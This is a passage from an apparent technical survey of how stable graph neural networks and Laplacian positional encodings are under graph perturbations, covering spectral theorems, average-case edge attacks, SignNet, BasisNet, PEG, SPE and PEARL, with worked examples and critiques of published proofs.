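The same 10% change moved the eigenvalue 1 by 0.1 and the eigenvalue 3 by 0.3, and it would move an eigenvalue of 100 by 10. A response that varies quickly at large eigenvalues is therefore sensitive even to small proportional changes in the edges.

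### The stability theorems

Gama and colleagues consider filters whose response never exceeds 1 in magnitude. They call such a filter Lipschitz if its response satisfies the earlier condition for absolute changes, which limits its slope to C everywhere. An integral Lipschitz filter satisfies the condition for relative changes, which limits the slope at λ to C/|λ|. With C = 1, the slope of an integral Lipschitz filter can reach 10 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.01 at λ = 100.

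For a change of size ε to a graph with N nodes, they prove two bounds on the distance between the filters, after matching the nodes:

- C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²), for absolute changes and Lipschitz filters
- 2C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²), for relative changes and integral Lipschitz filters

The term O(ε²) becomes negligible when ε is small. The eigenvector misalignment is δ = (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1, where V holds the eigenvectors of S and U holds those of the change E. It is 0 if E and S have the same eigenvectors, and it never exceeds 8 because ‖U − V‖ is at most 2.

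The proof for absolute changes goes as follows:

1. To first order in E, the change in Sᵏ is a sum of k products, each with one S replaced by E.
2. For an eigenvector v of S, the vector Ev splits into a part along v, of length at most ε, and a remainder of length at most δε.
3. The part along v shifts the eigenvalue, which changes the response by at most Cε.
4. The remainder mixes v with other eigenvectors. Its effect depends on ratios such as (h(λ₁) − h(λ₂))/(λ₁ − λ₂), which are also at most C.
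5. Adding the remainders for all N eigenvectors contributes the factor √N.

Whoever designs or trains the filter can control C, but δ depends on how the graph changes. For a graph of 1,582 nodes, the factor 1 + δ√N can reach 319. If all edges grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, a third theorem gives a bound of 2Cε, without this factor. But the proof neglects a term that contains √N, so the bound is independent of the graph's size only for very small changes.

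Part of the dependence on N comes from using the spectral norm. With the Frobenius norm, a standard argument gives a cleaner result for Lipschitz filters. Let v be an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, and w an eigenvector of Ŝ with eigenvalue μ. Then

- vᵀ(S − Ŝ)w = (λ − μ)vᵀw
- vᵀ(H(S) − H(Ŝ))w = (h(λ) − h(μ))vᵀw

The second number is at most C times the first in absolute value. Squaring and summing over all pairs of eigenvectors gives ‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖_F ≤ C‖S − Ŝ‖_F. This bound holds for changes of any size and has no misalignment term. Deleting one edge changes the adjacency matrix by √2 in this norm, so it changes the filter's output by at most 1.41C for a signal of length 1, however large the graph is.

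A full network alternates filters with a nonlinearity σ that never increases the difference between two numbers. If each filter changes by at most Δε, Gama and colleagues prove that a network with L layers and F features per hidden layer changes by at most

Δ · L · F^(L−1) · ε + O(ε²)

For L = 3 layers of F = 64 features, L · F^(L−1) is 12,288. The factor is this large because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the errors of all the filters that feed a feature add up at every layer. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) gives the version with one feature per layer, where the factor is L.

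### Can a stable network separate high frequencies?

Suppose a task depends on telling apart two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 100 and 101. A linear filter could do this with h(100) = 1 and h(101) = 0, which keeps the first eigenvector and removes the second. If every edge weight rises by 1%, the eigenvalue 100 becomes 101, and the filter removes the part of the signal it should keep. An integral Lipschitz filter with C = 1 avoids this failure because its responses at 100 and 101 differ by at most 0.01, but that also means it can barely separate the two eigenvectors.

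Gama and colleagues conclude that a linear filter cannot be both stable and able to separate features at large eigenvalues. For uniform changes in the edge weights, this follows from the definitions. If h is the filter's response, the difference h(101) − h(100) measures both how well the filter separates the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 100 and 101 and how much its output changes when the weights rise by 1%. The limit applies only to eigenvalues whose ratio is close to 1. For example, an integral Lipschitz filter with C = 1.5 can have a response of 1 at eigenvalue 50 and 0 at eigenvalue 100.

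They argue that a network can get around the limit because its nonlinearity moves some of the signal to lower frequencies, where a stable filter can vary quickly. ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with 0, does this on the three-node path. It turns the highest-frequency eigenvector, (1, −2, 1), into (1, 0, 1), which is 2/3 times (1, 1, 1) plus 1/3 times (1, −2, 1). The (1, 1, 1) part, which has eigenvalue 0, accounts for two thirds of the squared length.

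A filter that averages the nodes uses only the part of a signal at the graph Laplacian's zero eigenvalue. Reweighting the edges doesn't change this eigenvalue, so the filter is perfectly stable. However, it can't distinguish (1, −2, 1) from (1, 0, −1), because both average to 0. If we scale the two signals to length 1 and apply the ReLU, their averages become 0.27 and 0.24, so the same filter can tell them apart, though not by much.

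The theorems do not cover this step, because they bound how much a network's output changes, not how well the network separates different signals. Gama and colleagues support the argument with examples and diagrams. The argument also has exceptions. For any signal v, ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v. If v is a high-frequency eigenvector, ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) therefore differ only at that high frequency, and a filter that passes only lower frequencies gives the same output for both. The claim that this mechanism explains why graph networks outperform linear filters is an interpretation.

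### The movie-recommendation experiment

Gama and colleagues tested stability on MovieLens-100k, a collection of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users. Each of the graph's 1,582 nodes is a film, and edges join films with similar ratings. Each signal is one user's ratings, with 0 for unrated films. The task is to predict the rating, from 1 to 5, that each of 583 users gave *Star Wars*.

One experiment compared a bank of linear filters, a one-layer network with unrestricted filters, and the same network with a training penalty that favours integral Lipschitz filters. Their root mean square errors were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83, respectively, with standard deviations of about 0.15 across five splits of the data. In a similar test by Gama and Ribeiro, the penalty barely changed the error, which was 0.8655 with the penalty and 0.8640 without it.

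Gama and colleagues imitated a badly estimated graph by recomputing the similarities between films from smaller samples of the ratings, then ran the trained networks on the resulting graphs. The output of the integral Lipschitz network changed about a tenth as much as that of the unrestricted network, and the unrestricted network was only slightly more stable than the linear filters. The theoretical bounds were far above the measured changes. The researchers also tried rescaling the edge weights artificially. Small rescalings made almost no difference to any of the three models, and the integral Lipschitz network was the most stable under larger ones.

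The gain in stability therefore came mostly from restricting the filters, not from the ReLU. The experiment does not test the argument about high frequencies, because the linear filters were as accurate as the unrestricted network. A better test would include linear filters under the integral Lipschitz restriction, on a task that depends on high frequencies. If the argument is right, those filters should lose accuracy while the restricted network does not.

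### Averaging over the node data

The theorems above concern the signal for which the output changes most. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) instead takes a given signal and averages over random changes to the edges. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, average over signals for a given change to the graph.

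Let Δ = H(S) − H(Ŝ) be the change in the filter, and let K be the matrix whose entry K_ij is the average of x_i · x_j over the data. The squared change in the output is xᵀΔᵀΔx, which is the sum of x_i · x_j · (ΔᵀΔ)_ij over all pairs of nodes. Taking the average replaces x_i · x_j by K_ij, so

average of ‖Δx‖² = Σ K_ij · (ΔᵀΔ)_ij, over all i and j

This formula is exact, holds for changes of any size and depends on the data only through K. It also implies that at most a tenth of signals can have a squared change ten or more times the average.

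The average change in a graph filter's output can be far below the worst case. If we delete one edge from an unweighted graph of 1,000 nodes and use the adjacency matrix as the filter, the output changes by up to 1 for a signal of norm 1. If the signal points in a random direction, the typical change is √(2/1,000), or about 0.045.

The formula also shows which edges matter most for given data. With the adjacency matrix as the filter, changing the edge between nodes u and v contributes K_uu + K_vv, so edges between nodes with large values matter most. If a second change affects the edge between u and another node t, the two interact:

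- If we add both edges or delete both, the interaction is 2K_vt.
- If we add one and delete the other, it is −2K_vt.

If a network has two communities whose data agree within each community and have opposite signs across them, K_vt is negative when v and t belong to different communities. Deleting an edge between u and a member of its own community and adding one between u and a member of the other therefore causes a larger change than the two edits would separately. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain the success of an older attack that makes these same edits.

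When the filter is the Laplacian, an edge contributes twice the average of (x_u − x_v)², which is zero if its two ends always have the same value. Two deletions at the same node can offset each other. On a three-node path with data (1, 0, −1), deleting either edge gives a squared change of 2, and deleting both also gives 2 rather than 4, because the effects on the middle node cancel. Zhang and colleagues argue that such offsetting is impossible because the average of (x_u − x_v)² obeys the triangle inequality, but this average is a squared distance and need not obey it.

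Zhang and colleagues' bound for networks with several layers is also wrong as stated. The proof replaces the squared length of a sum with the sum of the squared lengths, which omits the cross term. A square of four nodes gives a counterexample. If every node starts with the value 1 and the network has two layers that sum over neighbours, with weights of 1 and ReLU, each node ends with 4. After we delete two opposite edges, each node ends with 1, so the squared change is 4 × 3² = 36, which exceeds the bound of 32. Restoring the cross term makes the bound grow with the square of the depth, like the earlier worst-case bound they compare it with. The error does not affect the formula for a single filter.

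### Attacks based on the average

Zhang and colleagues used the single-filter formula to design an attack. It searches for the edge changes that maximise the average change in the filter's output, without using the correct labels. For speed, it first allows fractional edge changes, improves them step by step, and then keeps the largest. They compared their attack with random changes and with an attack that maximises the worst-case change.

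They attacked trained networks on MUTAG, on ENZYMES (600 protein graphs in six classes) and on Cora, a citation graph of 2,708 scientific papers. The graph convolutional network (GCN) scales each edge by its nodes' degrees, as in the normalised Laplacian, and counts each node as its own neighbour. The GIN does not scale its edges. Zhang and colleagues simplified the GIN's learned functions to a single layer, so the two networks differ mainly in their filters. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

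| Data and network | No change | Random changes | Worst-case attack | Average-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 70.0% | 73.2% | 69.2% | 42.9% |
| MUTAG, GIN | 82.9% | 70.5% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| ENZYMES, GCN | 56.3% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 44.3% |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 56.8% | 45.8% | 39.8% | 36.8% |
| Cora, GCN | 80.1% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 77.9% |
| Cora, GIN | 74.9% | 71.8% | 73.8% | 56.7% |

In these six cases and three more with a simpler linear network, the average-case attack always changed the output most, and in eight of the nine it also reduced accuracy most. The exception was the GIN on MUTAG, where random edits reduced accuracy more, even though the attack changed the output more than three times as much. This can happen because a large change in a network's output does not necessarily change the predicted class.

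Normalising the filter limits how much it can amplify a signal. The GCN's filter never amplifies a signal, whereas the GIN's can amplify it by a factor that grows with the degrees of the nodes. This may explain why the GCN lost 2 percentage points under the attack on Cora, where some papers have many links, while the GIN lost 18. On MUTAG the GCN lost more than the GIN, so a normalised filter does not guarantee stable predictions.

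These changes were large. Zhang and colleagues changed 1,000 edges in Cora, a network with 5,429 edges. For the molecules and proteins, they allowed changes to up to 5% of n² edges, where n is the number of nodes. That allows up to 16 changes in a molecule of 18 atoms, which needs only 17 bonds to hold together. The MUTAG results also come from a test set of only 38 molecules.

### Do the bounds say anything?

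Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, compare each stability bound with a limit on how far apart any two of the network's outputs can be, whatever the input graphs. They call a bound informative if it is smaller than this limit. Any other bound is not useful, because the limit already holds however much the graph changes.

For a GIN, let q be 1 plus the largest degree in either graph. Summing over a node and its neighbours lengthens the features by a factor of at most q. If each layer's learned function lengthens them by at most w, then after L layers the output is no longer than (wq)^L · ‖X‖, where X holds the input features. Two outputs can therefore differ by at most

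2 · w^L · q^L · ‖X‖

Changing the graph alters the sum in each layer. If s is the spectral norm of the change in the adjacency matrix, the direct effect in one layer has a factor s instead of q, and the other layers still contribute q each. Adding up the effects of all L layers gives the stability bound

L · s · w^L · q^(L−1) · ‖X‖

The stability bound divided by the limit is sL/(2q), so the bound is informative exactly when s < 2q/L. The weights and features cancel, so the ratio can be calculated from the graphs alone. Unlike the spectral theorems, this result does not require the change to be small.

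Gany and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges of Cora and of a set of MUTAG molecules in several ways. The largest degree in Cora is 168, so q = 169. Random deletion gave s = 4.23, and with two layers the ratio is 4.23 × 2 / (2 × 169) = 0.025. No atom in the MUTAG molecules has more than three neighbours, so q = 4. Random deletion gave s = 1.27, and with eight layers the ratio is 1.27 × 8 / (2 × 4) = 1.27, so the bound is larger than the limit that ignores the change.

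| Edges deleted | s | Ratio, 2 layers | Ratio, 8 layers | Uninformative from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 4.23 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 80 layers |
| Cora, attack on predictions | 3.77 | 0.022 | 0.089 | 90 layers |
| Cora, densest parts | 9.20 | 0.054 | 0.218 | 37 layers |
| MUTAG, random | 1.27 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 7 layers |
| MUTAG, attack on predictions | 1.41 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 6 layers |
| MUTAG, densest parts | 1.55 | 0.39 | 1.55 | 6 layers |

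On Cora, the attack aimed at the network's predictions produced a smaller s than random deletion did. The bound depends on the size of the change to the matrix, so it is of little use for predicting which changes will cause errors.

Gany and colleagues point out that an informative bound can still be very loose. For two layers with w = 1, the bound on Cora allows the output to change by 1,430 times the length of the input features. This looks good only compared with the limit, which is 57,122 times that length. Both figures are inflated because they use the largest degree to estimate how much summing can lengthen a signal. In a star with 168 outer nodes, for example, the largest degree is 168, but the adjacency matrix lengthens a signal by a factor of at most √168, or about 13.

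The same test applies to Gama and colleagues' theorem for relative changes. Their filters never lengthen a signal, so two outputs for a signal of length 1 differ by at most 2. With C = 1, 1,582 nodes and the largest possible misalignment, the first-order bound is 638ε, which is below 2 only if ε is less than about 0.003. If all edge weights change by nearly the same proportion, the bound is 2ε, which stays below 2 for much larger changes.

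### Attention networks

In a graph attention network (GAT), each node takes a weighted average of its own features and its neighbours'. The network computes the weights from the features, and they add up to 1 for each node. Gany and colleagues analysed GATv1, the original version, with a single set of attention weights per layer.

Averaging cannot produce a feature vector longer than the longest one it averages. If M is the largest length that the learned weights allow at one node after the last layer, the outputs at N nodes, stacked into one vector, have length at most √N · M. Two such vectors therefore differ by at most 2√N · M.

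The stability bound contains one term for each layer whose attention weights change when the edges change. The term for the last layer is √(2N) · M · f, where f is the Frobenius norm of the change in the adjacency matrix. Changing a single edge makes f equal to √2, so this term is at least 2√N · M, which equals the limit. Any earlier layers only add to it, so the bound is never informative, however small the change to the graph.

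This is a weakness of the proof and does not show that attention networks are unstable. Whenever a node gains or loses a neighbour, the proof allows for all of the node's attention moving to different nodes, which would change its list of attention weights by up to √2. But losing a neighbour that received 1% of the attention changes the list by at most 0.014. Gany and colleagues prove this sharper estimate for one layer with fixed features, using the share of attention that goes to the added and removed neighbours. They have not yet extended it to a whole network.

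## Why are Laplacian eigenvectors unstable inputs, and how can a network use them?

The networks in the previous section receive only edges and node features, so they give all six nodes of the hexagon the same output when the nodes have identical features. A network that predicts missing links from these outputs cannot tell a pair of neighbours from a pair of opposite corners. Wang and colleagues attribute graph networks' poor results on link prediction to this loss of node identity.

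Positional encodings remove this blind spot. Numbering the nodes would also distinguish them, but the output would then depend on the numbering. Laplacian eigenvectors are instead computed from the graph itself. On the three-node path, the eigenvector (1, 0, −1) gives one end the coordinate 1, the middle 0 and the other end −1.

Let the columns of a matrix V be the eigenvectors of the Laplacian L, each scaled to length 1, and let λ be the list of eigenvalues in increasing order. A node's encoding is its row of V, usually cut to the first d entries. The first d columns minimise the total squared difference in coordinates across the edges, so neighbours tend to get similar coordinates. The full set of eigenvectors and eigenvalues determines the graph, because L = V diag(λ) Vᵀ.

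### One graph, many sets of eigenvectors

If v is an eigenvector, so is −v, and a program may return either one, depending on its algorithm. With 8 eigenvectors, a graph therefore has 2⁸ = 256 equally correct encodings.

Repeated eigenvalues make this worse. The hexagon's Laplacian has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and the two eigenvectors place the six nodes evenly around a circle. Rotating the circle by any angle gives another valid pair, so there are infinitely many encodings. Repeated eigenvalues are common in practice. Symmetric molecules often have them, and a graph with several unconnected pieces has the eigenvalue 0 once for each piece.

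A network that treats these coordinates as ordinary features can give two different predictions for the same graph. The distance between a graph and itself is 0, so no stability constant can bound the difference between those predictions.

### Close eigenvalues

Even when all eigenvalues are distinct, a small change to the graph can turn the eigenvectors sharply. Take a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 and 1 + g on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its eigengap, the difference between consecutive eigenvalues, is g. Now set both off-diagonal entries to 0.001. This changes the matrix by 0.0014 in Frobenius norm, and the eigenvectors turn by an angle θ with

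tan 2θ = 2 × 0.001 / g

If g is 0.5, they turn by about 0.1 degrees. If g is 0.001, they turn by 31.7 degrees.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version. Let Z hold the first d eigenvectors of a matrix without repeated eigenvalues, and let Z′ hold those of the changed matrix. There are arbitrarily small changes E for which

min over sign flips S of ‖Z − Z′S‖_F ≥ 0.99 · ‖E‖_F / (smallest eigengap)

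apart from a term that is negligible for small E. The smallest eigengap is taken over the first d + 1 eigenvalues. The proof turns the two closest eigenvectors by a small angle t in their common plane and leaves the eigenvalues alone. The eigenvectors then move by √2 · t and the matrix by only √2 · t times the gap. For g = 0.001 the ratio is 1,000. (If the closest pair is the last eigenvector kept and the first one dropped, only one of the two belongs to Z, and the factor should be about 0.7 instead of 0.99.)

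By the lemma, at least one small change is this damaging, but many are not, such as the uniform 10% rise in edge weights in the previous section. The damaging change need not correspond to an edit of the graph's edges, but it can. For example, a triangle with equal edge weights has the eigenvalue 3 twice. If edge 1–2 becomes 0.1% heavier, the eigenvector (1, 1, −2) keeps the eigenvalue 3 and (1, −1, 0) moves to 3.002. If the edge becomes 0.1% lighter instead, (1, −1, 0) moves to 2.998 and comes before (1, 1, −2). The second column of the encoding therefore switches from (1, 1, −2) to (1, −1, 0), and no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other.

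Larger graphs are more exposed to this instability because their eigenvalues are closer together on average. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian all lie between 0 and 2, so the average gap on n nodes is at most 2/(n − 1), or about 0.1 for 20 nodes and 0.002 for 1,000. Unstable encodings still worked well in earlier experiments, but Wang and colleagues point out that those experiments used at least 1,000 training graphs of no more than about 200 nodes each. They conjecture that the instability does more harm when the graphs are larger and the training set is smaller.

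### Random signs, SignNet and BasisNet

An early remedy was to flip the signs of the eigenvectors at random during training, so that the network learns to ignore the signs. This discards no information, but the network has to learn the invariance from examples, and a graph with d eigenvectors as input has up to 2^d sign patterns. Random flipping also doesn't address rotations within the eigenspace of a repeated eigenvalue, or eigenvectors that change direction when the graph changes slightly.

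Derek Lim and colleagues instead built exact symmetries into the network. Their SignNet applies the same learned function f to an eigenvector v and to −v and adds the results, so f(v) + f(−v) is the same whichever sign the software returns. This discards only the arbitrary sign. When an eigenvalue is repeated, though, SignNet's output still depends on which basis the software chooses.

Their BasisNet handles that case too. It groups the eigenvectors by eigenvalue into eigenspaces and replaces each group V_k with its projection matrix V_k V_kᵀ, which is the same for every choice of basis. A separate sub-network processes the projections for each eigenspace dimension, and a final network combines the results. According to Huang and colleagues, BasisNet can approximate any continuous function of the eigenvectors that does not depend on the choice of basis.

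Both designs are unstable because they process each eigenvector or eigenspace separately. In the 2-by-2 example with g = 0.001, the projection onto the first eigenvector changes by 0.74 in Frobenius norm, more than 500 times the change to the matrix, and SignNet is fully subject to this instability.

BasisNet is also discontinuous where eigenvalues meet. In the triangle with equal weights, the eigenvalue 3 has a two-dimensional eigenspace. Making one edge slightly heavier splits it into two one-dimensional eigenspaces. The projection onto the first differs from the old projection by exactly 1, however small the change in weight, and BasisNet passes it to a different sub-network. Making every sub-network continuous does not remove this jump, because it occurs before the sub-networks receive their inputs. Also, if a new graph has an eigenspace of a dimension that never occurred in training,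 the weights for that dimension are untrained.

### PEG: distances instead of coordinates

Turning the hexagon's circle moves every node but leaves the distances between nodes unchanged. PEG, the layer that Wang and colleagues propose, uses the encoding only through these distances:

X̂ = ψ[(Â ⊙ Ξ) X W], with Ξ_uv = φ(‖z_u − z_v‖)

Here X holds the node features, W holds the weights, and Â is the adjacency matrix normalised by node degree. The vectors z_u and z_v are the encodings of nodes u and v, φ is a small learned function, ψ is a nonlinearity, and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The layer rescales each message along an edge according to the distance between the encodings of the edge's two nodes, and passes the encodings on unchanged.

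This also prevents the instability caused by most close eigenvalues. If two of the first d eigenvectors turn by 31.7 degrees in their common plane, they mix only with each other, so all the nodes rotate together and the distances between them stay the same. Distances change only when one of the first d eigenvectors mixes with one outside that set, so only the gap at the cutoff matters, γ = λ_(d+1) − λ_d.

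The Davis–Kahan theorem, a classical result about eigenvectors, makes this precise. Let D = ‖L − P* L′ P*ᵀ‖_F be the distance between two normalised Laplacians after matching. The theorem bounds the difference between the two encodings, after the best rotation or reflection, by 2.83 · D/γ. From this, Wang and colleagues derive a stability constant for the layer:

C = (7‖X‖/γ + 2 · d_max) · ℓ_ψ · ℓ_φ · ‖W‖ + 3/γ

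The factors ℓ_ψ and ℓ_φ are the Lipschitz constants of ψ and φ, d_max is the largest degree, and ‖X‖ and ‖W‖ are spectral norms. One constant covers all graphs only if the features are normalised to keep ‖X‖ bounded and γ never becomes too small. In a network of Twitch users, the gap at the cutoff was usually more than ten times the smallest gap, so the improvement over a method that depends on the smallest gap can be large.

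However, choosing d can be difficult when one network has to handle many graphs. For example, no d below 6 gives both the hexagon and the pair of triangles a gap after the d-th eigenvalue. The hexagon's ordinary Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, with gaps after the first, third and fifth. The pair of triangles has 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with a gap only after the second. The normalised Laplacian halves these eigenvalues, so the gaps stay in the same places.

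With all six eigenvectors (d = 6), no eigenvalue gap is needed, but the encoding becomes useless. The rows of the full matrix V are perpendicular and have length 1, so every pair of nodes is at distance √2, whatever the graph. PEG loses expressive power because it treats the first d eigenvectors as interchangeable and ignores their eigenvalues, so it cannot give more weight to the coarse shape of the graph than to fine detail. Adding eigenvectors to locate the nodes more precisely eventually makes all the distances between them equal.

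### SPE: smooth weights

Huang and colleagues keep the eigenvalues and use them to blend the eigenvectors. Their encoding is called SPE, for stable and expressive positional encodings:

SPE(V, λ) = ρ( V diag(φ₁(λ)) Vᵀ, …, V diag(φ_m(λ)) Vᵀ )

It works as follows:

1. Each learned function φ_ℓ turns the list of d eigenvalues into a list of d weights. Reordering the eigenvalues must reorder the weights in the same way, so equal eigenvalues always get equal weights.
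2. The matrix V diag(φ_ℓ(λ)) Vᵀ is the sum of the projections onto the eigenvectors, each multiplied by its weight. It has one entry for every pair of nodes.
3. A permutation-equivariant network ρ, in practice a GIN, turns the m matrices into one list of numbers per node.

The matrices in the second step resemble the graph filters of the previous section, with φ_ℓ as the frequency response, but SPE uses them to locate nodes rather than to filter node features.

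When all eigenvectors in an eigenspace get the same weight, the choice of basis doesn't matter. Similarly, when eigenvectors with close eigenvalues get nearly equal weights, their rotation has almost no effect. In the 2-by-2 example with g = 0.001, the eigenvectors turn by 31.7 degrees. Projecting onto the first eigenvector uses weights 1 and 0, and the result changes by 0.74. Weighting each eigenvector by its own eigenvalue uses weights 1 and 1.001. The weighted sum is then the matrix itself, which changes by only 0.0014.

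The stability theorem for SPE reads

‖SPE(L) − P* SPE(L′)‖_F ≤ (α₁ + α₂) · d^(5/4) · √D + (α₂ · d/γ + α₃) · D

where D and γ have the same meaning as for PEG, and the other constants are:

- α₁ = 2J · ΣK_ℓ, where J is the Lipschitz constant of ρ and K_ℓ that of φ_ℓ. Steeper weightings make it larger.
- α₂ = 4√2 · J · ΣM_ℓ, where M_ℓ is the greatest length of the list of weights that φ_ℓ can produce. This constant accounts for eigenvectors that turn.
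- α₃ = J · ΣK_ℓ, which accounts for the shift in the eigenvalues themselves.

The square root comes from a trade-off in the proof. Huang and colleagues group neighbouring eigenvalues whose gaps are below a threshold t. Treating the eigenvalues in a group as equal causes an error proportional to t. Different groups are at least t apart, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem the space spanned by each group's eigenvectors rotates by at most a multiple of D/t. A threshold proportional to √D makes both errors proportional to √D.

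The bound is very loose. For the 2-by-2 matrix with eigenvalue weighting and J = 1, it allows a change of 1.61, over a thousand times the actual change of 0.0014. The square root is also unnecessary in an important case, when SPE uses all the eigenvectors and each φ_ℓ acts on every eigenvalue separately. The Frobenius-norm argument for Lipschitz filters in the previous section then applies directly. Each weighted matrix changes by at most K_ℓ · D, so SPE is Lipschitz with constant α₃.

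The term with d/γ disappears when SPE uses all the eigenvectors. Otherwise, SPE gives every eigenvector after the cutoff a weight of 0, which creates another abrupt split. If only the first eigenvector of the 2-by-2 matrix is available, weighting it by its eigenvalue again gives a change of 0.74. Huang and colleagues call this dependence on γ inevitable for d below n, but a weighting that fades smoothly to 0 before the cutoff could avoid it.

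Smooth weights can still reveal structure that message passing misses. For the normalised Laplacian, take φ(λ) = (1 − λ)³, whose slope never exceeds 3 in absolute value between 0 and 2. Each diagonal entry of the weighted matrix is then the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after three steps. This probability is 1/4 for every node of the two triangles and 0 for every node of the hexagon.

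SPE cannot treat close eigenspaces very differently without losing stability. Huang and colleagues prove that it can approximate everything BasisNet can, but their construction needs a weighting with a Lipschitz constant of 1 divided by the smallest gap between distinct eigenvalues. In the 2-by-2 example, a weighting that falls from 1 to 0 between the eigenvalues 1 and 1.001 has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, which brings back the change of 0.74. The theorem on expressive power therefore allows weightings that are too steep for the stability theorem to be useful.

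SPE also takes a lot of time and memory. A full eigendecomposition takes time proportional to n³, and the weighted matrices need memory proportional to n². Huang and colleagues measured training times on sets of 1,000 random graphs, using models with about 60,000 parameters each. The table gives seconds per pass through the data.

| Nodes per graph | No encoding | PEG | SignNet | SPE | BasisNet |
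|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 3.42 |
| 80 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 5.81 | 4.03 | 40.85 |
| 160 | 1.06 | 1.41 | 21.15 | 55.26 | out of memory |
| 320 | 2.71 | 4.40 | 83.83 | out of memory | out of memory |

Models that ran out of memory got a second attempt with smaller batches, which may explain part of SPE's jump at 160 nodes.

### Encodings without an eigendecomposition

The return probabilities in the last example can be computed by repeated matrix multiplication, without eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues mention them, along with shortest-path distances, as encodings that avoid the instability of eigenvectors. But shortest-path distances can change sharply for other reasons. In a ring of 100 nodes, deleting one edge raises the distance between the two nodes it joined from 1 to 99.

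Kanatsoulis, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Positional Encodings with Graph Neural Networks*, use a graph network to learn the encoding. Their method, PEARL, first removes the node features. R-PEARL, the version for large graphs, then gives each node a random number, runs a message-passing network on the graph, and repeats both steps with new random numbers. It averages the outputs to get the encoding.

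Averages over random inputs can contain information about a node's position. Let q be a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and let A be the adjacency matrix. At node v, (Aq)_v is the sum of the neighbours' numbers, and (A²q)_v is the sum of the numbers at the ends of all two-step walks from v. Each random number is correlated only with itself, so the average of the product of these two sums is (A³)_vv, the number of three-step walks from v back to v. This count is 2 at each node of a triangle and 0 at each node of a hexagon. A nonlinearity such as this product is necessary because the average of a purely linear output would be 0 everywhere. Kanatsoulis and colleagues prove that R-PEARL, with powers as nonlinearities, can count the cycles of three to seven nodes through each node.

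B-PEARL, a variant for small graphs, replaces the random inputs with n fixed ones, one per node. Each input is 1 at its node and 0 elsewhere, and the encoding is the sum of the n outputs. If SPE's weightings are power series in the individual eigenvalues, B-PEARL is equivalent to SPE as Huang and colleagues implement it. Powers of the graph's matrix involve all the eigenvectors at once, so there is no cutoff and therefore no eigengap at a cutoff.

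The stability result for PEARL comes from the theorem of Gama and colleagues for absolute changes, with the eigenvector misalignment set to its maximum of 8. If the graph's matrix changes by ε in spectral norm, and the network has T layers of Lipschitz filters with constant 1, the average output changes by at most

(1 + 8√n) · T · ε

plus a term that is negligible for small ε. No eigengap appears, but the size of the graph does. The dependence on size is also stronger than the formula suggests, since the underlying theorem is about inputs of length 1. A list of n random numbers has a length of about √n, which makes the guarantee for R-PEARL grow roughly in proportion to n. Kanatsoulis and colleagues apply the same bound to B-PEARL, but their proof is for an average, and B-PEARL adds its n outputs without dividing by n.

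R-PEARL is also only approximately equivariant, because fresh random numbers give the same graph a slightly different encoding. By the theorem on sample size, an output computed with 100 samples has at least a 90% probability of being within 0.32 of its true average. This guarantee is weak for outputs whose variance is at most 1, but Kanatsoulis and colleagues report that 10 to 100 samples are usually enough in practice.

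PEARL takes much less computation than SPE. With a fixed number of samples, R-PEARL's running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. B-PEARL runs the network n times on a graph with n nodes, so its running time on sparse graphs grows with n².

PEARL saves this time partly by not distinguishing sharply between eigenvalues. A few rounds of linear message passing produce a low-degree polynomial in the eigenvalues, which cannot be steep if its values are bounded. For example, a polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 over the range from 0 to 2 needs a degree of about 1,000 or more to fall from 1 to 0 between the eigenvalues 1 and 1.001. A low-degree filter therefore cannot isolate one of two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are this close, but this also helps keep its output stable when those eigenvectors rotate.

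### Encodings in graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node computes a weighted average over all the other nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. In the standard design, the positional encoding is the only part that depends on the edges. The computation this attention requires grows with the square of the number of nodes, so it would be useful to train on small graphs and run the network on larger ones.

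Porras-Valenzuela, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings*, ask when this works for graphs whose nodes are random samples from one smooth surface, such as a terrain. This is a different kind of change from an edit to the edges, but the stability of the encoding matters in a similar way. As the sample grows, the transformer's output approaches that of an ideal transformer on the whole surface. At each node, the difference between the two is at most

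(C_V + 4e^(2B) · B · C_V) · Δ + (e^B · C_V + 2e^(2B) · B · C_V) · r, with B = C_Q · C_K

Here Δ is the error of the encoding relative to its ideal version, and r measures the spacing of the sampled points, which shrinks as their number grows. The constants C_Q, C_K and C_V bound the norms of the three learned matrices that determine the attention weights and the values to be averaged. An error in the encoding can grow by a factor of up to 31 if all three constants are 1, and up to about 95,000 if they are all 2, so the guarantee is only meaningful for transformers with small weights.

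The transformer's guarantee therefore comes from the encoding. For eigenvector encodings, Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues find that Δ depends on the surface's eigengap at the cutoff, which nobody can observe in practice. For encodings from a graph network such as R-PEARL, Δ depends on the Lipschitz constants of the filters, which the designer can control.

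## Why should stability help on unseen data?

Suppose the test data come from the same source as the training data. If we choose a function before seeing any data, its average loss on random examples is a good estimate of its expected loss, whether or not the function is stable. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error of this estimate is below 0.014 with 95% probability.

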